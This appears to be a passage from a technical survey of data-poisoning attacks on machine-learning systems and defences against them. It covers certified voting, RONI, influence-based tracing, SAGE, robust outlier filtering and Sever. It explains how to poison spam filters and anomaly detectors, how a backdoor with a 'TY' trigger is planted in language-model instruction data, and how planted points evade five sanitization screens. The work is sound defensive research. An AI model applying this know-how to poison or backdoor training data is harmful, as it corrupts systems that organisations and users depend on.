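Both figures are for an attacker with unlimited rounds. With only T rounds, the minimum rises to ((T − 1)/(T − D))^(T−1) points. Moving the centre five radii takes at least 3,125 points in six rounds, 199 in ten and 90 in twenty. A defender who retrains less often therefore forces the attacker to send more data or wait longer.

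Honest data at the start make the attack much harder. If N honest points already support the centre, the attacker's first point moves it only 1/(N + 1) of a radius, his second 1/(N + 2), and so on. The total is slightly less than the natural logarithm of (N + M)/N, so reaching D radii requires

M ≥ N(e^D − 1).

With N = 1,000 and D = 2, the attacker needs at least 6,389 points, which would make up 86% of the enlarged training set. But an intrusion just outside the sphere needs a much smaller shift. Moving the centre a tenth of a radius takes about 105 points, or 9.5% of the enlarged set. The number of points needed in this model grows in proportion to N, so more honest data at the start do protect the detector, and the attacker's fraction of the data is the natural measure.

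These calculations assume a powerful attacker, who knows the algorithm, its features and its current state, and who supplies every point that arrives after the start. In practice, honest traffic would continue to arrive and pull the centre back. Barreno and colleagues mention this extension but don't analyse it. The calculations also assume, in the defender's favour, that the detector never discards old data. If it kept only recent points, it would eventually discard the honest ones that hold the centre in place, and the number of points the attacker needs would no longer grow exponentially.

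### Training many models and letting them vote

A defender can also arrange the training so that a small number of bad examples can't change the result, without finding any of them. Levine and Feizi's method, deep partition aggregation, does this in three steps:

1. Divide the training set into k separate parts. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part using only its own content. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after division by k.
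2. Train one model on each part.
3. Ask all k models to classify each new input, and return the answer with the most votes.

Adding or deleting one example changes only one part, and so at most one vote. For this to hold, the assignment can't depend on an example's position in the file, because inserting one example could then shift thousands of others into different parts. Levine and Feizi also sort the examples and fix the random seeds, so that an unchanged part always produces the same model.

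Suppose the organisation trains 50 filters this way, and 34 of them vote to deliver an invitation while 16 vote to block it. The gap is 18 votes. Each vote that changes sides narrows the gap by two, so nine poisoned examples could at worst produce a 25–25 tie. If the organisation has decided in advance that ties count as legitimate, the invitation still gets through, and blocking it takes at least ten poisoned examples. If ties count as spam, the vote tolerates only eight. In general, the number of insertions and deletions that a vote tolerates is

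(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t)/2, rounded down,

where t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. Even a unanimous vote tolerates no more than k/2.

The organisation can calculate this from the data it has, even if that data already contains poison. If the actual training set differs from the honest one by no more than the tolerated number of examples, both sets give the same answer, though that answer may be wrong. The guarantee applies to one input at a time, so an attacker may be able to change the result for another message with fewer examples if its vote is closer. As *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out, the method covers backdoors as long as the trigger can't fool models trained on clean data.

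The method reduces accuracy because each model learns from a small share of the data. Levine and Feizi tested it on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. The last column below gives the number of changes that the vote could tolerate on at least half of the test images while still classifying them correctly.

| Training set | What the attacker may do | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Changes tolerated |
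|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Insert or delete images | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | Insert or delete images | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | Insert or delete images | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Insert or delete images | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Insert or delete images | 1,000 | 44.5% | None |
| CIFAR-10 | Change labels only | 50 | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | Change labels only | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |

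Digits are easy enough to classify that a model trained on about 20 of them is right half the time, and combining the votes of 3,000 such models works well. Photographs are harder, so dividing CIFAR-10 into more parts weakens the models so much that the guarantee shrinks. Even the best setting for CIFAR-10 tolerates bad data in only 0.018% of the training set.

The two bottom rows show how much depends on what the attacker is allowed to do. If the attacker can change only labels, the images are trustworthy, and every model can use all 50,000 to learn general visual features. Each model then needs only a few labels to match those features to classes.

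The National Science Foundation and NIST helped fund this work, and its acknowledgements list two numbers with the prefix DARPA uses for its contracts.

### Improvements to voting

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by letting each part of the data contribute to several models, while still limiting any one example's influence. Further gains may be small in general. The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a task takes n clean examples to learn, a training set of N can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. If so, partition and vote is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the individual models learn from as few examples as possible. If each part stays the same size as the collection grows, the number of parts grows too, so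 the number of poisoned examples tolerated can grow in proportion and the tolerated fraction can stay the same.

Levine and Feizi's arithmetic assumes that one poisoned example is enough to change a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many labels must be changed to flip each model's vote. If five filters all vote to deliver a message, three changed labels could reverse the result under the old assumption, so the vote tolerates two. If the filters need 4, 6, 7, 9 and 12 changed labels, flipping three votes takes at least 4 + 6 + 7 = 17, so the vote tolerates 16.

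On CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues could guarantee tolerance of a median of 219 changed labels with ten models, compared with 173 with 1,000 models of the same type. They conclude that dividing the data into very many parts may be unnecessary. The evidence is limited because their main results cover only changed labels and networks wide enough to be treated mathematically as a simpler kind of model. The advantage of fewer parts also depended on a setting that makes each model less sensitive to individual examples. When that setting was weak, more parts helped. Levine and Feizi's 1,000 models had tolerated 392 changed labels on the same dataset, well above the 219 achieved with ten models.

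Some kinds of data are hard to divide. Graph neural networks learn from linked items, such as papers that cite each other, and dividing the data breaks the links. In the experiments in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), splitting the links among more than about 30 parts made the vote less accurate than a network that did not use links at all. Using the models to fill in missing labels and links before the final training brought accuracy back to between 70% and 80% in most of the tests with changed labels.

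In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) also used voting with a small language model, which they trained to choose the right software tool for a request. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 parts of 100 and trained a separate version of the model on each. To make the vote choose a different tool, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples in the median case, or 0.5% of the training set. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model without this training. The guarantee also protects the wrong choices, which were about a third of the total. Running all 500 versions in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per request instead of 0.3, though enough processors working in parallel could remove the delay.

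Longer answers are harder to protect because changing one word can change everything that follows. Ghitu and Wicker tested three models trained on human preferences between answers, with the data split into 20 parts. The best voting scheme added a run-off between the two leading choices. It guaranteed, on average, about the first eight tokens (words or pieces of words) of an answer if the attacker could poison one example, and about one token if the attacker could poison nine.

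In a separate test they poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than the guarantee covers, and voting still helped. In the worst case for a single model, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time, and voting reduced this to 5.7%. That result holds for the attack they tried, and an attacker who designed data to defeat the vote might do better.

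## Testing each training example by its effect on the model

Voting among many models limits the effect of planted examples but leaves them in the training set. A defender can try to remove them by measuring how each example affects the model. The Berkeley group's RONI test does this for SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. The 2008 paper that introduced RONI also showed how to poison SpamBayes, and how that attack works explains why RONI catches some planted messages and misses others.

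### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes learns one number for each word, which measures how strongly the word suggests spam. Suppose the training set holds N_S spam messages and N_H legitimate ones, and that the word w occurs in N_S(w) of the spam and N_H(w) of the legitimate mail. The raw score is

P(w) = N_H N_S(w) / (N_H N_S(w) + N_S N_H(w)).

The formula compares the share of spam that contains the word with the share of legitimate mail that does. A word found in 4% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail scores 0.8, and a word equally common in both scores 0.5.

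Raw scores for rare words are unreliable, so SpamBayes pulls them towards a neutral value:

f(w) = (s·x + N(w)·P(w)) / (s + N(w)).

Here N(w) is the number of training messages that contain the word, x is the neutral value and s is its weight. Nelson gives the defaults as x = 0.5 and s = 1. A word seen once, in a spam message, therefore scores 0.75 instead of 1.

The filter judges a new message by up to 150 of the message's words, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. A statistical test combines the word scores into a message score between 0 and 1. By default, SpamBayes treats a message as legitimate up to 0.15, as spam above 0.9, and as "unsure" in between. A legitimate message marked "unsure" is nearly as bad for the user as one marked as spam, because somebody has to look for it.

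### Poisoning the filter through its vocabulary

Nelson and colleagues assumed that an attacker can write the body of an email but has little control over its headers. They also assumed that the victim correctly labels all the attacker's messages as spam, which makes this clean-label poisoning.

Suppose the organisation's 10,000 training messages are half spam and half legitimate, and a supplier's name occurs in five legitimate messages and no spam. Its raw score is 0. An attacker now sends 101 spam messages containing the name, all of which enter the training set. The number of spam messages rises to 5,101, and the score becomes

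P = (5,000 × 101) / (5,000 × 101 + 5,101 × 5) ≈ 0.95.

Smoothing barely helps, since it only raises the starting score from 0 to 0.08 and leaves the final one at about 0.95. The attack has much less effect on common words. If a word occurs in 2,500 of the legitimate messages and 1,000 of the spam messages, the same attack raises its score only from 0.29 to 0.30. The attack therefore works mainly through names, technical terms and other rare words that indicate a message is legitimate.

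Each word's score depends only on its own counts and the two totals, so an attacker can add words to a message without weakening the message's effect on the scores of the other words. If he knows nothing about the victim's mail, his best plan is to include every word he can, which is called a dictionary attack. Nelson and colleagues tried this with an English dictionary of 98,568 words and with the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of postings to Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups.

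They tested the attacks on the TREC 2005 corpus of 52,790 spam and 39,399 legitimate messages, which is based on email from the energy company Enron. At a contamination rate α of 1%, the Usenet version made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. In a later run, Nelson measured 37% for the Usenet list and 18% for the English dictionary, which lacks the slang and misspellings of real email. An idealised attack containing every possible word reached 96%.

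The 1% is a share of messages, and the attack messages were very long. When attack messages made up 2% of the messages, those in the English dictionary version of the attack contained seven times as many words as the entire original collection.

An attacker who knows roughly what a message will say can send much shorter emails. In a focused attack, he fills his spam with words he expects in one particular message, such as a rival's bid for a contract. In the 2008 experiments, which used only 20 target messages, the attack changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets when the attacker knew 30% of the words in each. Nelson later repeated the work with targets of more than 100 words. When the attacker knew half of each target's words and controlled 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified more than 90% of the targets.

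Nelson also tested a "pseudospam" attack, which aims to get spam delivered rather than to block legitimate mail. The attacker sends harmless text under the headers he will later use for spam. If the victim files these messages as legitimate, the filter learns to associate the headers with legitimate mail. When the messages made up about 1% of the training set, the filter missed more than 80% of the attacker's later spam, compared with about 10% before the attack. The attack depends on the victim accepting unsolicited mail as legitimate, which Nelson considered less likely than the conditions for the other attacks.

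He found signs that someone was already trying something similar. Between 2006 and 2010, his colleagues received emails of strings of unusual words with no sales pitch. He suspected these were attacks on their filters, but saw too few to poison a large commercial service.

### Reject On Negative Impact

A defender could leave the attack messages in the collection and move the filter's cut-offs instead. If an attack raises every message's score by a similar amount, spam will still score higher than legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues tested this defense by choosing new cut-offs from half of the training data. The filter stopped marking legitimate mail as spam, but it marked almost all spam as "unsure" even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the messages.

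Their other defence was RONI, which tests each candidate message as follows:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random from mail already in the collection.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the candidate.
3. Run both filters on the validation messages and count how many more mistakes the candidate causes.
4. Repeat with four more draws and average the results. Reject the candidate if the average loss is large.

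The effect of one message is visible because the training sets are small. The candidate is one of 21 messages, about 5% of the set. In a collection of 10,000, its effect would be too small to notice.

Nelson and colleagues tested 120 ordinary spam messages and 15 copies of each of seven dictionary attacks. About half of the 50 validation messages were legitimate. Each attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. Any cut-off between these two figures catches every attack without a false alarm, but 120 messages are too few to show that the false-positive rate is low.

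Barreno and colleagues ran a larger test in 2010 with 100 training and 100 validation messages per draw. They set the cut-off by measuring the effect of 50 messages presumed honest, instead of picking it by eye, and rejected any candidate whose effect was more than three standard deviations worse than the median. RONI again caught every dictionary attack, but it also rejected 2.8% of legitimate mail and 3.1% of ordinary spam. Without any attack, a filter trained on the remaining messages recognised 95% of legitimate mail, down from 97%, and 87% of spam, up from 80%, apparently because some ordinary spam had made the filter worse at recognising spam.

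The method largely failed against focused attacks. It removed 7% of the attack messages when the attacker knew a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker knew them all. With all the words known, only 21% of the target messages reached the inbox after screening. A focused attack damages one future message, and the validation set may contain nothing like it. The attack messages were easier to detect when the attacker knew more of the target's words, probably because the extra words also occurred in other people's mail.

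RONI tests one message at a time, which an attacker could also exploit. Barreno and colleagues used attack messages that each contained a whole dictionary. If the attacker split the dictionary across hundreds of short emails, each would change the scores of far fewer words and might pass the test, even though together they did the same damage. The 2010 experiments don't show how well RONI would handle this.

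RONI also made training roughly 100 times slower in the 2010 experiments, though the researchers had not optimised their code or run it in parallel. It can also delay learning about new kinds of spam. The first examples of a new kind may look more like legitimate mail than like old spam, so training on them can increase errors on the validation set and lead RONI to reject them.

### Estimating the effect without retraining

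Training SpamBayes only requires counting words, so retraining it a few thousand times is practical. If training a neural network takes an hour, testing each of 50,000 images by leaving it out would take more than five years on the same machine. Influence functions estimate the effect of leaving out each image from a single trained model. Statisticians were using them by the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied them to modern machine learning in 2017. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes them as deep learning's version of the influence curve, which in robust statistics measures how far one data point can move an estimate.

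The calculation starts from a model whose parameters minimise the total training loss. At that point, small changes to the parameters no longer reduce the loss, because the pulls of all the training examples cancel out. Removing an example z takes away its pull, and the parameters settle in a slightly different place. Let g_z be the gradient of the loss on z, which gives the direction and strength of its pull. Let H be the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that measures how firmly the rest of the data hold the parameters in place. Removing z shifts the parameters by approximately

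H⁻¹g_z.

If g_q is the gradient of the loss on some other input q, the loss on q changes by approximately

g_qᵀH⁻¹g_z.

A negative result means that the model would do better on q without z, which makes z a suspect.

An average, the simplest model, shows how accurate the estimate can be. Suppose 100 invented readings have an average of 10, and one of them is 60. The average is the value θ that minimises the sum of ½(θ − x)² over all readings x. The gradient for the reading of 60 is 10 − 60 = −50, and H is 100 because each reading contributes 1. The formula predicts that removing that reading will change the average by −50/100 = −0.5. The exact change is −50/99, or about −0.505.

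Large networks are harder because H has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with a million parameters it has a trillion entries. Practical methods approximate H or leave it out. Gradient similarity replaces H⁻¹ with a constant and checks whether training on z would move the model in a direction that helps or hurts on q. Other methods add up such comparisons over several versions of the model saved during training. The defender still needs a gradient for every training example, but doesn't have to retrain.

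The shortcuts don't all estimate the same thing. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that any influence score depends on three choices: which behaviour to explain, how to change the example's role in training, and how the model then adapts. They tested these choices on a simple classifier of clothing images, where they could calculate the effects accurately. The ranking of training examples from full re-optimisation, which influence functions approximate, was almost uncorrelated with the ranking from a single gradient step. Rankings also changed when the researchers explained the model's raw score for a label instead of its loss. Two tools can therefore flag different examples even when both calculate correctly.

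The linear estimate became less accurate as the change to an example's weight grew. It also assumes that training has reached a stable minimum, which large networks often don't reach. Li and colleagues found that choosing a measure close to the behaviour of interest helped find mislabelled examples and trace the outputs of language models. An investigator who wants to know why the filter blocked an invitation should therefore measure each training example's effect on that decision, since a general measure of loss may point to other examples.

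### Tracing a bad output back to its source

Data attribution is the general name for tracing a model's output to the training examples responsible. To use it to detect poison, the defender needs an input q to explain, such as a case the model has already got wrong. The defender can instead use the total loss on a trusted set. This approximates RONI with less computation, but it will miss a focused attack for the same reason RONI does.

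Backdoors make a good test because the experimenter knows which examples to look for. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1% of the training images, 50 in each class, had a small black-and-white grid in the corner. The backdoor worked almost every time and didn't change accuracy on clean images. Given an image with the grid, influence-based methods did poorly at finding the training images that had created the backdoor. The paper's own method, InfoLoss, found nearly all of them.

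Redundancy is one likely reason for the failure. If 50 training images contain the same trigger, removing one leaves 49, and the model's response to the trigger hardly changes. Actually retraining the model without that image would have the same problem, so a more accurate approximation of retraining wouldn't necessarily help.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) found that gradient methods also did badly on language models. The experimenters poisoned 5% of 5,000 instruction-answer pairs by adding the prefix "TY" and changing the sentiment of the answer. The poisoned examples otherwise closely resembled the clean ones, and gradient-based methods consistently failed to separate them. RepT, which traces gradients through the model's internal representations, scored nearly perfectly on a measure that combines the share of poisoned examples found with the share of flagged examples that were poisoned.

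In both experiments, the successful method was the paper's own, and the experimenters chose a simple, fixed trigger. Both also began with an input that set off the backdoor. That suits an investigation after an incident, when the defender has such an input and wants to find out who supplied the data, but a defender screening a new training set doesn't yet have one.

### Screening against verified examples

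A defender who has no input on which the model fails can compare the training data with examples that somebody has checked. This is related to measuring influence, because Li and colleagues show that the similarity between two inputs' representations equals the effect that a single, simplified training step on one input has on the model's output for the other. A similarity score doesn't account for the training label or the model's current mistakes, but it takes little computation.

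The checked examples must be correct, and sometimes also new to the model. For example, the detector in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) needs trusted data that the model has not trained on, so the experimenters took it from the test set. Many other methods need between 100 and 1,000 verified clean images, and one needs a fifth of the training set.

A trusted set can fail badly if even a little of it is poisoned. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence from *Meta-Sift* (Zeng and colleagues, 2023), which tested five defences that rely on a trusted set. Their performance collapsed when less than 1% of the set was poisoned, and one detector did worse than chance with a single poisoned image among 100. Human inspection may not keep poisoned images out. Forty-eight professional annotators examined images from 16 attacks and missed more than 86%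 of the poisoned images that had altered features but correct labels.

Meta-Sift tries to build the trusted set automatically by ranking the images in a poisoned dataset and returning a clean subset of whatever size the user requests. Han and colleagues instead used the ranking to discard the 1,000 lowest-ranked images. On CIFAR-10, this removed at most about 105 of 500 poisoned images. This is weak evidence against Meta-Sift, because a method that can pick out 1,000 clean images may not be good at ranking the worst ones.

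SAGE, Han and colleagues' own method, uses a small verified set that includes known poison. For CIFAR-10 it needs 22 images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two that an expert has confirmed as poisoned. The defender first trains a network on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, so that images of the same class get similar representations. The network then stays fixed. For each unverified image i, SAGE calculates

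p_i = Σ_j exp(τ·sim(i, j))·g_j / Σ_j exp(τ·sim(i, j)),

where both sums run over the verified images j. The similarity sim(i, j) is the cosine of the angle between the two representations, and g_j is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one. The scale τ, learned with the network, controls how much the closest matches count. SAGE removes the image if p_i is at least 0.5.

Because there are twenty clean images and only two poisoned ones, SAGE removes a candidate only if it is distinctly more similar to the poisoned images. Suppose τ = 13, near one of the values that Han and colleagues report, and a candidate has a similarity of 0.6 to every clean image. If its similarity to both poisoned images is 0.8, p_i is 0.57 and SAGE removes it. If that similarity is 0.75, p_i is 0.41 and SAGE keeps it.

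Training the network took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and each pass over 50,000 images took four minutes. Han and colleagues first tested three attacks that make the model misclassify one chosen image, with 500 poisoned images in each training set. Without a defence, two of the three attacks succeeded in 75% to 100% of trials. SAGE found at least 480 of the poisoned images on average and cut the attacks' success rates to between 0% and 5%. It removed between 769 and 995 images in total, so its false-positive rate was between about 0.6% and 1%. A rival defence discarded more than 20,000 images to hold one of these attacks to the same 5%.

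SAGE did less well on other tests. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it found only about half of the poisoned images, though the attack's success rate still fell from 30% to 10%. On CIFAR-10, it cut the success rates of four clean-label backdoors from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. When Han and colleagues picked the verified clean images at random instead of taking equal numbers from each class, the number of unpoisoned images SAGE removed rose from around 200 to between 1,500 and 2,200.

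The stated requirements do not include the work of finding two poisoned images. If 1% of the training set is poisoned, an expert who recognises every poisoned image must inspect about 200 images on average to find two. An expert who misses 86% of them, as the annotators in the 2023 study did, must inspect about 1,400. SAGE is therefore best suited to use after an incident, when investigators have already found some of the poison.

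Han and colleagues did not test the method against an adaptive attacker. They suggest that such an attacker could make the poisoned images less alike, so that finding two reveals little about the others, though each image might then do less damage. They also didn't test what happens if a poisoned image gets into the verified clean set. The network learned from everyday photographs, so the method would need to be tested on medical images or text before being used there. The US Army Research Office and the Office of Naval Research partly funded the work.

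### When to test examples by their effect

RONI and similar tests suit a model that is quick to retrain and an attack that does broad damage. If the organisation's spam filter takes one minute to train, a hundredfold increase means less than two hours of training a week, which the organisation can run overnight. For a network that takes a day to train, the same increase means more than three months of training. The defender then has to rely on influence estimates, which are most useful for investigating a known failure.

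The harm must also show up on data that the defender holds, and the defender can partly control whether it does. An organisation that fears losing invitations to tender can put several dozen past invitations in the validation set. A message aimed at the next invitation may then visibly worsen the model's results on that set. But the organisation has to guess what the attacker wants, and no validation set can cover every possible target or trigger.

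The validation data must also be trustworthy. The 2008 version of RONI drew its validation messages from the existing collection, which works only if that collection is still mostly clean. If an attacker has been sending mail for months, the test may favor messages that agree with his. A small trusted set is safer than thousands of unchecked messages. A defender with no verified data has to look for examples that are unusual compared with the rest of the training set.

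## Screening training data for statistical outliers

A defender with no verified examples can compare the training points with one another and discard outliers, the points that lie far from the rest. This can work because planted data usually have to differ from genuine data to change what a model learns. Success depends on how the defender measures distance and on whether the planted points have already distorted that measurement.

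### Small models that vote on network traffic

In 2008 Gabriela Cretu, Salvatore Stolfo and colleagues at Columbia University applied this idea to intrusion detectors, which train on recordings of traffic too long for anyone to check by hand. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, credit them with introducing the term "data sanitization" to machine learning. Cretu and colleagues argued that in a long recording, any one attack appears only in a few short stretches. Their method uses this in three steps:

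1. Cut the recording into short time slices and train a small model of normal traffic on each.
2. Ask every small model whether each item in the training set looks normal.
3. Remove the items that enough of the models call abnormal, and train the final detector on the rest.

Suppose a recording has 100 slices and a worm was active during three of them. The three models trained on those slices may accept the worm, but the other 97 were trained without it and vote to remove it. Levine and Feizi's models, by contrast, vote only on new inputs.

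The same vote can remove honest traffic, such as a monthly backup, which appears in as few slices as the worm does. An attacker can also evade the vote by sending a little malicious traffic in every slice, because all the models then learn to accept it. The slowly growing junk traffic in Nelson's experiments was persistent in this way.

### ANTIDOTE and a sturdier measure of spread

Nelson and colleagues ran those experiments on a monitor for Abilene, a backbone network across the United States with 12 nodes and 15 links. The monitor records the volume of traffic on every link at regular intervals, producing one list of numbers per interval. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the few directions in which these lists vary most, and the monitor treats variation along those directions as normal. It subtracts the normal part from each new list and raises an alarm if the remainder, called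 the residual, exceeds a threshold.

An attacker who plans to flood the route between two nodes can prepare by sending junk traffic, or chaff, along it while the monitor is training. The chaff increases the variance in the direction corresponding to that route. With enough chaff, PCA includes this direction in its model of normal traffic, so the later flood leaves only a small residual.

ANTIDOTE, the Berkeley group's remedy, replaces PCA with a robust form called PCA-Grid, which picks directions with a large median absolute deviation (the median distance from the median) instead of a large variance. The readings 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 have a median of 12 and a median absolute deviation of 1. If an attacker changes the 14 to 1,000, both figures stay the same, but the variance becomes enormous. ANTIDOTE also calculates its alarm threshold from a different distribution, because the old formula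 would have flagged too much normal traffic with PCA-Grid.

Nelson compared the two detectors on 144 possible routes for a flood. They performed about equally well on unpoisoned data. With chaff at a relative volume of 10%, PCA became much worse at telling floods from normal traffic, while ANTIDOTE became only slightly worse. PCA also had weak spots without any poisoning. Its residuals for traffic between Chicago and Los Angeles were consistently small, so a flood there would have been hard to notice. PCA-Grid left large residuals on nearly every route.

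### Why distance misses poison in many dimensions

Abilene's monitor handled a few dozen measurements at a time. A spam filter may use thousands of features, which makes outliers much harder to detect.

Suppose each honest message is a list of 5,116 independent, normally distributed numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1. (A collection of Enron email that researchers often use in poisoning experiments has 5,116 features.) The squares of these numbers add up to about 5,116, so a typical honest message lies √5,116 ≈ 71.5 units from the centre, and nearly all lie within two units of that distance. If an attacker moves ordinary messages 10 units in one fixed direction, their distance from the centre rises to about √5,216 ≈ 72.2, which is still within the range of honest messages. A screen based on distance will miss them, although together they pull the average in that direction.

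The attacker can do far more damage by putting a message's whole distance of 71.5 units into one direction. The message still passes, and if 5% of the messages do this, the average moves by about 3.6 units. The possible damage grows with √d, where d is the number of features. In *Sever*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018) therefore put the contamination rate that naive outlier removal can tolerate on the order of 1/√d, or roughly 1.4% in this example.

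Statisticians have long known of estimators without this weakness, such as the Tukey median, which extends the ordinary median to many dimensions. But *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) describes a "striking tension" between robustness and efficient computation as the number of dimensions grows. In 2016, two groups independently found the first efficient robust methods for estimating a mean and covariance in high dimensions. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) presented one group's method, and the 2017 paper developed a practical version of it.

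### Filtering along the direction of greatest variance

PCA treats the directions of greatest variance as normal. The new filter treats unexpectedly large variance as evidence of poisoning. It works as follows:

1. Calculate the average of the points and the direction in which they vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is no larger than honest data could plausibly produce, stop and report the average.
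3. Otherwise, score each point by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
4. Draw a random cut-off between zero and the highest score, remove every point that reaches it, and return to step 1.

Some versions reduce the weight of high-scoring points instead of deleting them.

Suppose that honest points have variance 1 in every direction, and that 5% of the training set consists of planted points, all 10 units from the honest average in the same direction. They move the overall average by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. If k is their distance from the honest average, the variance in that direction becomes

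(1 − α)(1 + αk²) = 0.95 × (1 + 0.05 × 100) = 5.7.

No other direction has a variance much above 1, so this one stands out. Each planted point scores 9.5² ≈ 90, while the average honest point scores 1.25. A random cut-off between 0 and 90 is above 20 nearly four times out of five. If the honest points are normally distributed, a cut-off above 20 removes every planted point and hardly any honest ones.

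If the attacker places the same points only 2 units away, the average moves by only 0.1, but the variance rises to just 1.14, which the defender may not be able to distinguish from ordinary variation. Another round of filtering would remove about five honest points for every planted one, because honest points now contribute 84% of the total score.

The attacker therefore has to choose between points that are easy to find and points that do little damage. If s = αk is the shift in the average, the variance is (1 − α)(1 + s²/α). A defender who stops filtering when the variance falls to 2 limits the shift to 0.10 when α = 1%, 0.24 when α = 5%, and 0.75 when α = 30%. For small α, the limit grows roughly in proportion to √α, and it does not depend on the number of features. Spreading the planted points out doesn't help the attacker, because for a given shift, points in one place add the least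 variance.

This protection requires that the honest data have limited variance in every direction and that the defender know roughly what the limit is. Suppose 3% of the organisation's honest mail is in Portuguese. These messages share hundreds of words that the rest of the mail lacks, so they form a distant cluster, and the filter may remove them all. If the defender raises the permitted variance to keep them, an attacker can also insert messages that differ more from the rest. Diakonikolas and colleagues acknowledge that real data often have a few directions with very large variance and say that a better method would allow for them.

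### Sever: filtering the pull on the model

Sever extends outlier filtering from estimating an average to training a classifier, which is usually what a defender wants. It filters gradients, which measure how each example would change the model. Planted examples can affect the model only through their gradients, so to change it much, a group of them must have large gradients that point in roughly the same direction. The gradients in the training set then vary widely along that direction, even if the planted examples themselves look ordinary.

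Diakonikolas and colleagues train a model on all the data using any standard method, calculate each example's gradient at the trained model, and subtract the average gradient. They find the direction in which the gradients vary most and score each example by its squared component in that direction. They then remove the highest-scoring examples, retrain, and repeat. For a model that predicts a number y as w·x, the gradient is x(w·x − y), so an example scores highly when its features are large, the model fits it badly, and its gradient lies along the direction of greatest variation.

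Sever's theorem covers an attacker who inspects the honest data and then replaces any fraction α of it. If the honest gradients have variance of at most σ² in every direction, and their average is close to the true average, Sever has at least a 9 in 10 chance of finding a model that small adjustments could barely improve on honest data. The remaining slope of the average loss is on the order of σ√α, whatever the number of features. This limits only the average harm. Blocking a single message, such as the next invitation to tender, would barely change the average, so the theorem doesn't rule out an attack that does so.

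The guarantee is weaker for classifiers that a spam filter might use. The bound on their excess loss grows roughly with the fourth root of α, so halving it requires reducing contamination sixteenfold. The theorem also requires on the order of d/α examples. For the Enron collection at α = 1%, that is about half a million messages, ignoring constants, but its training set has 4,137.

In their experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues used a simpler procedure that removes a fixed share of the highest-scoring points for a fixed number of rounds. It has no variance test to determine when to stop, and the defender must guess α to set the share. The experiments therefore test this simpler procedure, and the theorem does not guarantee their results.

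In one experiment, a model predicted the activity of drug compounds from 410 features. The attackers planted records that cancelled the relationship between the features and the outcome, so that the model would ignore the features. When the planted records equalled 10% of the clean data (α ≈ 9.1%), Sever's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for simpler methods and 1.23 on clean data. Most of the simpler methods did worse than no screening because they deleted clean records, which gave the planted ones more influence. Grants from the National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research supported several members of the team.

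### When most of the data are untrusted

Sever needs a large majority of the training data to be honest. If only a fifth of the messages are honest, an attacker can fill the rest with four invented sets of messages, each as consistent as the real one. Nothing in the data identifies the honest fifth, so no method can be sure of returning the right model. This extends the argument behind Kearns and Li's limit from two indistinguishable situations to five.

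Moses Charikar, Jacob Steinhardt and Gregory Valiant proposed two ways around the problem in 2017. The learner can return a short list of answers and guarantee that at least one is close to correct. In the example, the list needs at least five entries, and more if the share of honest data is smaller. Alternatively, the defender can use a small trusted set to choose the right answer. A few dozen verified messages may be too few to train a spam filter but enough to choose among five filters.

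Diakonikolas and colleagues identify two practical drawbacks of the 2017 algorithm. It requires solving a large semidefinite program, an optimisation problem over matrices that is slow to solve for big datasets. It also produces a noticeably less accurate model than ordinary training, even on data that contain no outliers.

### Attacks that pass five simple screens

Koh and colleagues tested how much damage an attacker could do by planning for outlier removal, using five common screens that each removed the most suspicious 5% of each class. The attacker could add poisoned examples equal to at most 3% of the clean data (α = 2.9%), so every screen could have removed all of the poison if it had ranked the examples correctly.

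| Screen | What it removes | How the attacker passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Points far from the average of their class | Keeps the planted points within the limit |
| Slab | Points far from their class average along the line between the two class averages | Keeps the planted points within the limit |
| Loss | Points that fit badly with a model trained on all the data | Makes the model fit the planted points |
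| Singular value decomposition (SVD) | Points that lie outside the main directions of variation | Draws one of those directions towards a cluster of planted points |
| Nearest neighbours | Points far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | Puts the planted points next to one another |

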